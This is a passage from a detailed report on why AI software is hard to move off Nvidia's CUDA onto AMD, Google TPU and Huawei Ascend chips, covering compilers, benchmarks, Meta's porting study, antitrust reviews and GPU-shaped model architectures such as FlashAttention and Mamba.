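A common language would make translation unnecessary. Apple proposed one, OpenCL, and the Khronos Group, a standards body whose members include Nvidia and AMD, published the first version in December 2008, less than two years after CUDA's release. A program written in OpenCL could run on any company's chip if that company supplied a compiler.

Nvidia supplied an OpenCL implementation but had little reason to make it as good as CUDA. It supported only version 1.2 for years after Khronos released 2.0. Apple began to phase out OpenCL in 2018, and in 2020 version 3.0 made most of the features added after 1.2 optional. Programmers who wanted their code to run everywhere had to avoid any feature that one major vendor lacked. Ireland expects any open standard to have the same problem, since chip makers will always put more effort into their own software.

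More recent projects leave more of the work to a compiler. Google's XLA compiles a whole model at once, for TPUs or GPUs. TVM, which began at the University of Washington, can try many versions of a kernel on the actual chip and keep the fastest. Triton lets programmers describe operations on whole tiles and arranges the individual threads for them. MLIR is a toolkit of shared parts for building such compilers. Mojo, from the start-up Modular, is a new language that resembles Python. All of these still need somebody to write and tune a component that produces good instructions for each kind of chip.

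These projects can produce correct programs much more easily than fast ones. A compiler produces correct programs by following the language's rules, which are the same on every chip, but making those programs fast requires choices that depend on the chip. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a circuit that fetches data in the background, so Triton kernels often run best on them with four to seven stages of work under way at once. Zhang and colleagues found that about two stages worked best on AMD's MI350X, which has no such circuit, because extra stages only filled up its shared memory. A program gives the same answer with either setting. Together with other changes, the right settings made one of Meta's kernels run 2.5 times faster on the MI350X.

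Sometimes a program needs a different method to run well on a new chip. The MI350X consists of eight smaller chips joined together. When thousands of threads add to one shared counter, these chips have to coordinate every update, and kernels that do this heavily can take more than ten times as long as on Nvidia's B200. The engineers solved the problem by having each block of 1,024 threads add up its own results and then update the counter once, which cuts the number of updates by a factor of up to 1,024. A compiler that only translated the original program correctly would have kept the slow method.

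Kitching and van Dongen reply that compilers for ordinary processors already make good use of very different chips, and that GPU compilers could do the same. Their example is moving data between the threads in a group. AMD's GPUs have a slow method that handles any rearrangement and a faster one, built into the wiring, that handles only certain patterns. SCALE recognizes those patterns and uses the faster method. Spectral Compute advertises programs that run 5.94 times faster with SCALE than with HIP on AMD's GPUs. The figure comes from the seller and probably reflects a favorable case, but it suggests that some of the speed lost in moving from CUDA is due to unfinished compilers, which more funding can fix.

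### The supply of engineers

A rival that matched all this software would still need customers with engineers who could use it. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia counted about 5.9 million developers who used CUDA and its other tools. Far fewer can write a fast kernel, since most call libraries that other people wrote, but the figure does show how many would start a new project with Nvidia's tools out of habit.

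Universities helped create that habit. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, taught a GPU programming course with Wen-mei Hwu at the University of Illinois in 2007, the year CUDA came out. Their 2010 textbook used CUDA and became a standard work. Like the typists who learned on Remington's keyboard, students gained a skill they could take to almost any employer.

AMD has dealt with this partly by making HIP similar to CUDA. It also offers a course for programmers who already know CUDA, so they can keep most of what they have learned about the language. Their knowledge of how to make a program fast transfers less well. Zhang and colleagues found that one setting for the MI350X's matrix circuits sped up a kernel's forward pass, in which a model calculates its output, but slowed the backward pass, in which it learns from its errors. Engineers learn such things by trial and error, and may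 never write them down.

*Generative artificial intelligence*, a 2024 opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, similarly observes that engineers at companies developing AI models need practical skills that they can acquire only by working with the models. Kernel writers likewise need experience with a particular chip, and few people have much experience with a new one. In The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, Modular co-founder Chris Lattner describes chip software as a niche field with few public examples. The scarcity of examples also limits what AI coding agents can learn from, although the agents may eventually ease the shortage of experienced engineers.

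The paper by Zhang and colleagues has 58 authors, 12 of them from AMD. Few companies could assemble such a group to make a second brand of GPU work well, and even fewer could do so for a start-up's chip that might not succeed.

Companies therefore buy expertise. AMD acquired the compiler start-ups Nod.ai in 2023 and Brium in 2025. Nvidia has done the same, and some of its purchases have taken experts away from projects that could have helped its rivals. In 2024 it bought OctoAI, which the creators of TVM had founded. It also bought a chip-software start-up from the engineer Bing Xu. More recently it licensed technology from Groq, a maker of chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured that deal to avoid an antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether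 Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

In some ways, engineers' skills tie a company to CUDA less strongly than its old code does. A rich company can hire a few dozen engineers to build a library that thousands of others use. But training more engineers who can do this takes time, and every company that launches a new chip competes for the same small group.

### What competition authorities have said

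The French opinion reported concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers need, though it noted that alternatives were beginning to emerge. The regulator had raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 and later opened a case against the company. The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* reported in July 2026 that the case's two main subjects were reliance on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies. The regulator had not yet brought charges. If it finds that Nvidia abused its position, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

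The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, discussed CUDA in a 2025 background paper for competition officials. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* warns that a customer who wants different hardware may have to replace its whole set of software "at significant expense". It adds that such barriers don't necessarily result from illegal conduct. Because of these barriers, rivals often publish their software as open source, which lets them share the cost of catching up.

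The European Commission was less concerned about Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai, whose software distributes jobs among GPUs, and approved it in December 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* reports that the Commission considered Nvidia dominant in data-center GPUs but found that it would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs work badly with competing job-management software. That finding concerned software that runs above CUDA, where customers had other options.

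The US Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that the department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider practices for years.

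A regulator could make Nvidia drop the license terms that restrict translation, which would help ZLUDA and reassure companies that want to use it. But this would not make AMD's kernels run faster, so even a ruling against Nvidia would remove only some of the barriers to switching.

### Developers who never touch CUDA

Most AI researchers write in PyTorch and have never written a CUDA kernel. One argument is that CUDA therefore matters much less than its reputation suggests, since PyTorch code doesn't have to change with the chip. Marshall Choy of the Korean chip start-up Rebellions told The Next Web that CUDA "is no longer a factor" when companies run finished models. Choy has a commercial interest in this claim, but Meta's experience supports it. More than 60% of the types of model that Meta has in service, weighted by the computing resources they use, can run on AMD's GPUs.

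At a meeting of competition officials in December 2025, Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor expert at the OECD, countered that PyTorch still relies on each chip maker's own software (OECD, *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure*, 2026). Amazon's internal documents once described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's AI chips, even though many of its customers would have been using frameworks such as PyTorch.

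PyTorch hides CUDA from most users, so a chip maker doesn't have to retrain millions of people. It still has to provide the software beneath PyTorch, as Google is doing with TorchTPU and Amazon with TorchNeuron. The cost then falls mainly on the chip maker and a few very large customers, who can spread it over many chips.

Switching to a new kind of chip is easier for running finished models than for training new ones. It is worth tuning a finished model for a particular chip because the model will do the same work many times. Researchers try out far more models than they release, too many to tune each one by hand, so they need the chip maker's libraries to be fast on almost anything they might try. A company could therefore run models for its customers on a new kind of chip well before its researchers were willing to give up their GPUs.

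## What it costs in practice to move AI software to another chip

Engineers can measure some of what is lost in switching chips by running the same code on both and comparing what works and how fast it runs. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, did this for the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, using an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU. They tested functions individually because a whole program stops at the first one that fails, so later problems go unseen. For each framework, they took the 20 most common functions in a large collection of public Python code and drew five more at random from each tenth of the popularity ranking. After exclusions, this left 63 functions for PyTorch. They ran the framework's own tests of each function on both chips.

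On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. The 20 most popular functions did no better than the rest. Among the 43 functions that the researchers could time on both chips, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. `torch.argsort`, which works out the order of a list of numbers, slowed down the most. It took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

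The TPU hardware was not the main problem, because 97% of the JAX functions passed on the same chip and 92% of those timed ran faster there than on the GPU. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind. The PyTorch timings probably exaggerate the slowdown users would have experienced, because PyTorch then reached TPUs through a system that gathered operations and compiled them together, which is slow for a single tiny operation. Convolution, a heavy operation common in image models, took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU as on the GPU.

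These results are now mainly of historical interest. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes two later attempts to connect PyTorch to TPUs, using the example of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. vLLM moved from the old system to one that translates PyTorch operations into JAX, and is now moving to TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. According to Google's *TorchTPU*, the goal is for developers to be able to move a training script to TPUs by changing one setting and none of its core logic.

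Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the first large model to run well on TorchTPU, took hundreds of engineering hours to adapt. In Ibarra and colleagues' tests, Google's seventh-generation TPU then produced up to 50% more output per dollar than Nvidia's B200. The advantage was smaller when each user received text faster, and Nvidia stayed ahead with 4-bit numbers, which this TPU can't process directly. Even at 900 hours and $300 an hour, adapting the model would cost only $270,000. But the engineers could draw on a compiler and kernels that Google had spent years developing, and a start-up with a new chip would have to pay for those as well.

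### How fast AMD's software has improved

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an automated benchmark that repeatedly measures how fast accelerators serve openly available models. It counts speed in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. When the chip and the model stay the same between runs, any improvement must come from software or settings.

SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that on March 1, 2026, AMD's MI355X produced at most 349 tokens a second per GPU with Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. By March 26 the maximum was 2,687, or 7.7 times as high. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the increase to one change in vLLM.

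The change concerned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, using parallel units called heads. AMD already had a fast kernel for it, which accepted 16 heads per GPU. When vLLM split Kimi across eight GPUs, each GPU received only eight heads, so vLLM used a slow general kernel instead. The repair duplicates the eight heads to make 16. Some of the 7.7-fold gain probably came from better settings, since the best result in late March used four GPUs, which gives each GPU 16 heads without the repair. With eight GPUs on both dates, output at the same load rose 4.7-fold.

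On paper, AMD's MI355X has 11% more 16-bit computing speed than Nvidia's B200. At the start of March it delivered less than a tenth of the 4,021 tokens a second that SemiAnalysis reports for a B200, and 25 days later it delivered 67% of that figure. At the trend rate of progress, the gap shrank from about six years to one. Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 GPUs in a rack, was still about five times faster per GPU. Software could close only part of that gap, because AMD had no comparable rack on sale.

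SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports an even larger gain, up to 19-fold, between February 20 and May 19. The gain depends on how fast each user receives text, because a server can answer many users slowly or fewer users quickly.

| Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second per GPU, February | Tokens a second per GPU, May | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,259 | 4,861 | 3.9-fold |
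| 30 | 859 | 4,449 | 5.2-fold |
| 36 | 612 | 4,114 | 6.7-fold |
| 40 | 192 | 3,660 | 19-fold |
| 50 | Out of reach | 2,959 | – |

Peak output rose about fivefold, which is a fairer summary than the 19-fold figure. The 19-fold gain was measured at the limit of what the February software could do, where its output had already fallen sharply. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.48 per GPU-hour, the fivefold rise cut the lowest cost of a million tokens from 32 cents to 6 cents.

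Two AMD engineers wrote the three main software changes. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the gain to these changes, but AMD's own tests showed improvements of only 2%, 5% and 30% from them. Spreading each copy of the model over two or four GPUs instead of eight probably accounts for much of the rest.

A new model can therefore run several times slower than it should on AMD's chips, and a few engineers can recover most of the loss within weeks or months. SemiAnalysis found that on another model, GLM-5, the MI355X overtook the B200 on cost within about three months of the model's release, except when users wanted very fast responses. But a buyer who needs a model on its release day can't wait three months, and by then developers may have released another model with new operations to tune.

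AMD has also become quicker to support new models. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, AMD released its first public setup for dividing the stages of a model's work among separate groups of GPUs in January 2026, months after Nvidia did. For MiniMax M3, a more recent model, AMD had one ready on release day.

### Results from long coding sessions

The tests above use single requests, typically with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In August 2026, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, introduced a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on more than 1,000 chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, report that the median recorded request has 140,000 tokens of input and 396 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so a server can avoid much computation if it can store earlier results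 and retrieve them. This depends on software that manages memory and moves data between machines, as well as on fast kernels.

AMD did much worse on some of these tests. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.5* tests single requests and finds that the MI355X produces about half the output of a B200. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* tests coding sessions on the same model and puts Nvidia more than 20 times ahead at 90 tokens a second per user. Both companies' chips ran SGLang, another open-source serving program. As with the 19-fold gain, the ratio may be this large because AMD's software could barely reach that speed.

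For the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found Nvidia up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens a second. At that speed, Nvidia's tokens would have been cheaper even if AMD's chips had been free, because AMD's customers would have had to pay for so much more power and data-center space. However, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison*, an undated page of live results, gives Nvidia's B200 only a 14% cost advantage at almost the same speed. The difference may be due to newer or different serving software, so these ratios are not necessarily lasting properties of the chips.

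AMD's hardware can do more with better software. With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, the MI355X beat even Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 rack on performance per dollar for part of the range in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. But most AI laboratories don't want to use ATOM to serve their customers, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. They would have to leave the open-source programs they already know, which is another switching cost.

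Nvidia's software also keeps improving. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched the performance per dollar of a B200 running vLLM until August 21, when improvements from Nvidia and the software company Inferact put the B200 ahead. Older Nvidia chips can also fall behind when their software gets less attention. Kimi K3 runs poorly on Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, partly because nobody has tuned kernels for that combination. Some of the apparent difficulty of leaving Nvidia therefore comes from running models on chips that engineers have neglected, whoever makes them.

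Speed tests can miss errors in the answers. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's optimizations often worked separately but failed together. Before March 2026, combining two ways of dividing the DeepSeek R1 model among GPUs cut its score on a test of school mathematics from over 95% to nearly zero. AMD fixed that fault, but in July another fault still lowered the score from about 94% to 80% when the server handled 64 requests at once. A customer has to test for such errors before trusting a new chip.

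AMD's engineers also have too few GPUs to test their software on. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's capacity for internal development, and coding agents make the shortage worse because each agent needs GPUs to try out its code. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, which should eventually make CUDA code easier to move. But it uses different instructions from the MI355X, so AMD has to write and test new kernels while it maintains the old ones.

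### Meta's recommendation models

InferenceX measures how fast chips run trained models. The best evidence on moving training comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues at Meta and AMD, published in October 2026. Meta uses tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs to train its recommendation models. The study compares them with Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation with almost the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. The MI350X has 60% more memory (288 gigabytes against 180), while the B200 has faster links to neighboring GPUs.

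The engineers trained ten of Meta's working models on equal numbers of AMD MI350X and Nvidia B200 GPUs, from 8 to 128 of each, with the same number of examples in each batch. The MI350X processed between 82% and 130% as many examples a second as the B200. It was slower on six models and faster on four, and the geometric mean of the ten ratios was 101%. The comparison favored Nvidia, because Meta's engineers had spent years tuning these models for Nvidia's chips.

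Reaching that level required optimizing the software after translating it. On one model that ranks posts in a user's feed, the finished version trained 1.5 times as fast as the direct port, which equals about a year of progress at the trend rate. The engineers used the extra memory to process more examples at once, move large lookup tables from the host computer's memory onto the GPUs, and keep intermediate results that the program had previously discarded and recalculated. These changes increased training speed by 26%, and faster kernels increased it by about a further 19%.

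The memory changes are an example of co-design, in which engineers adapt a model to a chip's strengths. In a separate test on a small language model, the MI350X was 1.35 times as fast as the B200 because it had room in memory for all the intermediate results, while the B200 had to recalculate many of them. A direct port keeps choices made to suit the old chip, so it can hide the new chip's advantages as well as expose weaknesses in its software. The ten-model comparison mostly leaves out the benefit of co-design because it uses equal batch sizes. With larger batches, one model's speed on the MI350X rose from 94% of its speed on the B200 to 110%.

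Meta used AI agents for two parts of the work, the first of which was translating code from CUDA. An agent compiled the program, read the error messages and corrected the code until it compiled. If AMD had no equivalent of a small CUDA library, the agent could write a substitute.

The second was tuning. Human engineers wrote down what they had learned about the MI350X as rules, each with the conditions in which it applied. An agent recorded real inputs to a kernel, found what was slowing it down and looked for a matching rule. The agent then generated new versions of the kernel, and the system rejected any that gave wrong results or were no faster.

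The backward pass of one kernel, which handles user histories of different lengths, took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. The agent traced the delay to shared updates, which are slow on the MI350X. It applied the engineers' usual remedy and cut the time from 32 milliseconds to 14. The MI350X was then 15–20% faster than the B200 on this kernel, and the whole model trained 25% faster.

Across dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time about tenfold. This result is more useful to a buyer than a benchmark for kernel-writing agents because these were working kernels. But human experts had already found the main techniques, which would not be known at first for a new kind of chip.

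The near-equal speeds in Meta's result don't show that the MI350X would match a B200 at full power. Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, while B200s elsewhere commonly run at 1,000. It runs its MI350Xs at 1,000 watts, and Nvidia's chip still does more work per watt. Meta considers the extra power a minor cost beside the price of the hardware and says that the MI350X is cheaper overall.

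Matrix multiplication also took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X. One reason is that the chip has no circuits for TF32, a number format that some of Meta's models use, and must emulate it with three separate multiplications. This explains most of the 18% shortfall on the slowest model. The rest is due to less mature libraries, which AMD can improve without changing the chip.

Meta trains most of its recommendation models on 64 GPUs or fewer, so slow connections between machines do less harm than they would when training a large language model on many thousands. Zhang and colleagues say they have optimized language-model training on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but leave the detailed results for later work.

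Meta also had reliability problems with AMD's GPUs, which initially failed in ways it had not seen at smaller scale, including producing wrong results without crashing the program. Meta built checks that compare results across the GPUs in one machine and use voting to identify a faulty one. The rate of failed training runs on AMD's GPUs has fallen by more than half from its peak and is approaching that of Meta's Nvidia GPUs.

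A rough calculation shows why this work made sense for Meta. If all 58 authors had worked on the project for a year at $500,000 each, it would have cost $29 million. 20,000 GPUs cost about $260 million a year at $1.48 an hour each, SemiAnalysis' estimate for the similar MI355X, so the porting would have cost about a ninth of one year's spending on the chips. For a company with 200 GPUs, it would have cost as much as 11 years' spending on them. Smaller companies don't have to repeat all of the work, however, because Meta and AMD added their improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, where anyone can use them.

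### Chinese developers and Huawei's Ascend

Meta chose to add AMD's chips and could keep using Nvidia's while engineers fixed the problems. Chinese developers have had less choice, because US export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy and their government has pressed them to use Ascend, a line of accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei.

The best-known case is DeepSeek's attempt in 2025 to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend. Chinese regulators encouraged the switch after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference,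 which means running finished models, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). The training problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May.

The account comes from three unnamed people, but it fits Meta's experience that training is harder to move than inference. DeepSeek kept working with Chinese chips, and a week after the report it released V3.1, a model optimized for them (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*).

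Only part of the delay can be counted as a cost of leaving CUDA. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, a summary of the same report, lists unstable chips and slower connections between them as well as weaker software. Faster connections would require new hardware, and instability can come from either hardware or software. InferenceX can isolate the effect of software by testing the same AMD chip on two dates. Nobody has published a comparable test of DeepSeek's failed run, so the share of the delay that better software would have prevented is unknown.

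The distinction matters because engineers can reduce the delay caused by software, while the delay caused by hardware lasts until the developer gets more or better chips. Suppose export controls leave a developer with half as many chips, each with half the rated performance of the old ones. A two-month training run would then take eight months even with equally good software. If the new software also reaches only 60% of the share of peak speed that the old software did, the run takes more than 13 months. Engineers can work to remove the last five months, but not the first six months of delay. A company that chooses to move to a much better device faces only the software slowdown, which the device's higher speed helps to offset.

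## Model architectures designed around GPUs

A model's architecture is the set of operations it performs and their order. Two architectures that need the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time to run on the same chip. Nvidia has sped up its GPUs' tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, more than the rest of the chip. Researchers who want to train large models have therefore favored architectures that consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication.

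### The price of other operations

Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, can do 4,000 trillion matrix operations a second with 16-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. Its general-purpose circuits, which handle most of the other arithmetic, can do 130 trillion, so one non-matrix operation takes as long as about 31 matrix operations. On the H100, from 2022, the ratio was 15 to 1. The gap is wider for models trained with 8-bit numbers, which speed up the matrix units but not the rest of the work.

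If a share $f$ of a program's operations falls outside matrix multiplication, and the ratio is $r$, the program's running time compared with one that only multiplies matrices is

$$(1 - f) + r \times f$$

The table applies this to four GPUs. The older chips' speeds come from NVIDIA's technical description of Rubin, *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) and *Attn-QAT* (2026), a paper on low-precision attention.

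| GPU | Matrix speed against ordinary speed, 16-bit | The same, 8-bit | Running time if 10% of operations are ordinary (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 16 to 1 | – | 2.5 times |
| H100 (2022) | 15 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 2.4 times |
| B200 (2024) | 28 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 3.7 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 31 to 1 | 135 to 1 | 4.0 times |

The formula assumes that the chip does one kind of work at a time, but a good kernel overlaps different kinds. With perfect overlap, ordinary operations add no running time on Rubin until they make up about one in 32 operations. Above that share, they determine the running time. At 10%, even perfect overlap only reduces the running time from 4.0 times the baseline to 3.1 times.

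Exponentials are even slower to compute, and transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, use many of them. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, and a step called softmax uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026), a paper on computing softmax with light, reports that each of the H100's processing units can do 4,096 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. In GPT-2, an early language model, softmax accounts for under 0.6% of the operations on a text of 8,192 tokens but 22% of the running time. Part of that time is spent moving data, which better kernels avoid.

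### Capsule networks

Capsule networks, an architecture for recognizing images, show how GPUs and their software can put an unusual design at a disadvantage. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers instead of the single number an ordinary artificial neuron outputs. This is meant to help the network recognize rotated objects and how parts form a whole. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but were hard to run fast on GPUs and TPUs, whose libraries had no kernels for these operations.

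Researchers working on capsule networks could ask a compiler to generate the kernels they lacked. But when they tested this on an ordinary convolution, the compiler's kernel was still eight times slower than the existing fast kernels after an hour's search. In another test, a compiler took about 17 minutes to beat a hand-tuned CUDA kernel, but a full model may contain many kernels. The best solution was to rebuild the capsule operations from ones that PyTorch and TensorFlow already supported, although the resulting program copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as necessary.

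A researcher trying out a new architecture changes it constantly and would face these delays after each change. Barham and Isard concluded that the frameworks worked well for operations already known to be important but poorly for research into new ones.

The case is better evidence that unusual ideas are hard to test than that capsule networks would have succeeded. Much of the difficulty came from software, and languages such as Triton have since made new kernels easier to write. Capsule networks still haven't caught on, which suggests that the idea itself was at fault, but this evidence is weak because most researchers had moved on by the time these languages arrived.

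### Transformers and recurrent networks

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. After each token, the network updates its state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. Each update depends on the result of the previous one, so the network can't process the last token until it has processed all the others. As a result, a GPU that could do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time.

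A transformer in training processes all the tokens together. It arranges the data on them in three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and calculates

$$\text{softmax}(QK^{\top}) \times V$$

Attention consists of two large matrix multiplications with a softmax between them, and it takes more arithmetic than recurrence. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) count about $T^2N$ operations for attention over $T$ tokens, where $N$ is the size of the data for each token, and about $TN^2$ for a simple recurrent layer. With 8,192 tokens and an $N$ of 128, attention takes 64 times as many operations.

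A recurrent layer limited to the general-purpose circuits is faster than attention only when $T/N$ is greater than $r$. With an $N$ of 128, the text must be longer than about 2,000 tokens on an A100 and 3,900 on Rubin. If the transformer uses 8-bit numbers, the threshold on Rubin is about 17,000 tokens. Real thresholds also depend on memory and on the quality of the kernels, but each increase in $r$ raises them, which favors the transformer.

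Some of the recurrent network's handicap on GPUs came from the training method rather than the hardware. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to guess the states for all the tokens at once and then correct them together with Newton's method, a standard technique for solving equations by repeated approximation. About three rounds of correction were enough for adapted versions of two classic recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, including in trained models with 400 million parameters.

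### FlashAttention

Attention also had to change to suit GPUs, because its table of scores is too big for the chip's fast memory. For 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and occupies 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, while each of the A100's processing units has 192 kilobytes of fast memory. Standard kernels therefore wrote the scores to main memory, read them back for the softmax, wrote out the resulting weights and read those back for the second multiplication. The A100's main memory moves at most 2 terabytes a second, compared with about 19 for its fast memory.

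FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the whole table. The kernel loads one block of data at a time and adds the block's contribution to a running result. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until it reaches the last block. It therefore keeps the highest score so far, $m$, and when a new block contains a higher one, it scales down its earlier result:

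$$O_j = e^{m_{j-1} - m_j} \, O_{j-1} + e^{S_j - m_j} \, V_j$$

$S_j$ holds the new block's scores and $O_j$ is the running result before the division. The original kernel divided by the sum so far after every block and corrected the result at the next one, so it reached the same answer as the standard method. In training, it recalculated the scores when it needed them again. This added arithmetic but saved so much memory traffic that attention ran two to four times faster and used 10 to 20 times less memory. Dao then removed some of the remaining ordinary operations, for instance by dividing only once, after the last block, and roughly doubled the speed again, to 50–73% of the A100's peak.

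FlashAttention made it harder for rival architectures to compete with standard attention. Researchers had already proposed many approximations of attention that did less arithmetic, but Dao observed that most large training runs still used the standard form. After FlashAttention, a rival architecture had to outperform a kernel that experts had tuned for years, usually with a kernel its own inventors had written.

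### Mamba and Mamba-2

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a recurrent model with a simple update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

The input $x_t$ changes the state $h_t$, and $A_t$ sets how quickly the old state fades. The model calculates its output $y_t$ from the state. The state stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a transformer stores data on every earlier token. Because the update only multiplies and adds, a GPU can combine many steps instead of running them strictly in order. But Mamba couldn't use the GPU's matrix units, so it trained less efficiently than a transformer.

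Each entry in Mamba's state fades at its own rate. In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu made all the entries in a head's state fade at the same rate, $a_t$. This allowed them to write the whole layer as a matrix calculation that resembles attention without the softmax:

$$Y = (L \circ CB^{\top})\,X, \qquad L_{ij} = a_i \times a_{i-1} \times \cdots \times a_{j+1}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $L_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s contribution that remains at token $i$. Applying the matrix formula to the whole text would take as much computation as attention, so Mamba-2 divides the text into chunks. It uses the formula within each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens has only 128 states to link outside the matrix units.

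Mamba-2's new layer ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's and could handle a state eight times as large. It became faster than FlashAttention-2 at sequence lengths of about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed a slightly larger Mamba model and Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, when all three were trained on the same dataset.

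Dao and Gu acknowledged that the redesign slightly reduced expressive power, meaning the range of patterns a layer can represent. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), including Dao and Gu, add that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when the two need the same resources to run.

Mamba-3 adapts the design to GPUs in another way. When Mamba-2 generates text, it does so little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches that most of the chip sits idle. One version of Mamba-3 replaces the update with a matrix multiplication that does up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time. At 1.5 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on language tests by 1.2 percentage points, to 2.2 points above that of a comparable transformer.

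### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek has kept the transformer but changed its number formats and its attention. It trained its 2024 model, V3, largely with 8-bit numbers, which the H100's matrix units process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Small number formats can't represent very large values, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from April 2026, caps some values to keep 8-bit and 4-bit calculations stable.

V4-Flash also uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the earlier text. According to AMD, whose engineers adapted the model's training to the MI355X, some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and select the 512 most relevant entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and use all the entries. Both kinds of layer also use the latest 128 tokens unmerged. With a million tokens of text, a token attends to 640 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,900 in the second,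 instead of a million. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash needs about 10% of the arithmetic that its predecessor V3.2 did to produce a token.

GPUs are slow at reading scattered data because they are built to fetch neighboring values together. V4-Flash reduces the problem by having all 64 attention heads share the same entries, so a GPU can fetch each entry once and use it in a matrix multiplication for every head.

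The model still ran slowly on AMD's chips at first. Its new parts consisted of many small operations, and PyTorch ran each one as a separate kernel that accessed main memory. One step made 39 passes over a four-by-four table. Merging such operations nearly doubled the training speed and freed 22 gigabytes of memory. AMD had good reason to do this for a famous model, but an unknown laboratory with an equally unusual architecture would probably have had to write the kernels itself.

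### How chips and models adapt to each other

Chips and the software for attention have recently changed in response to each other. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) reports that Nvidia more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication between the H100 and the B200 but kept the same number of units for computing exponentials. For a block of 128 by 128 scores, the B200 takes 1,024 clock cycles to compute the exponentials, the same as for the two matrix multiplications combined.

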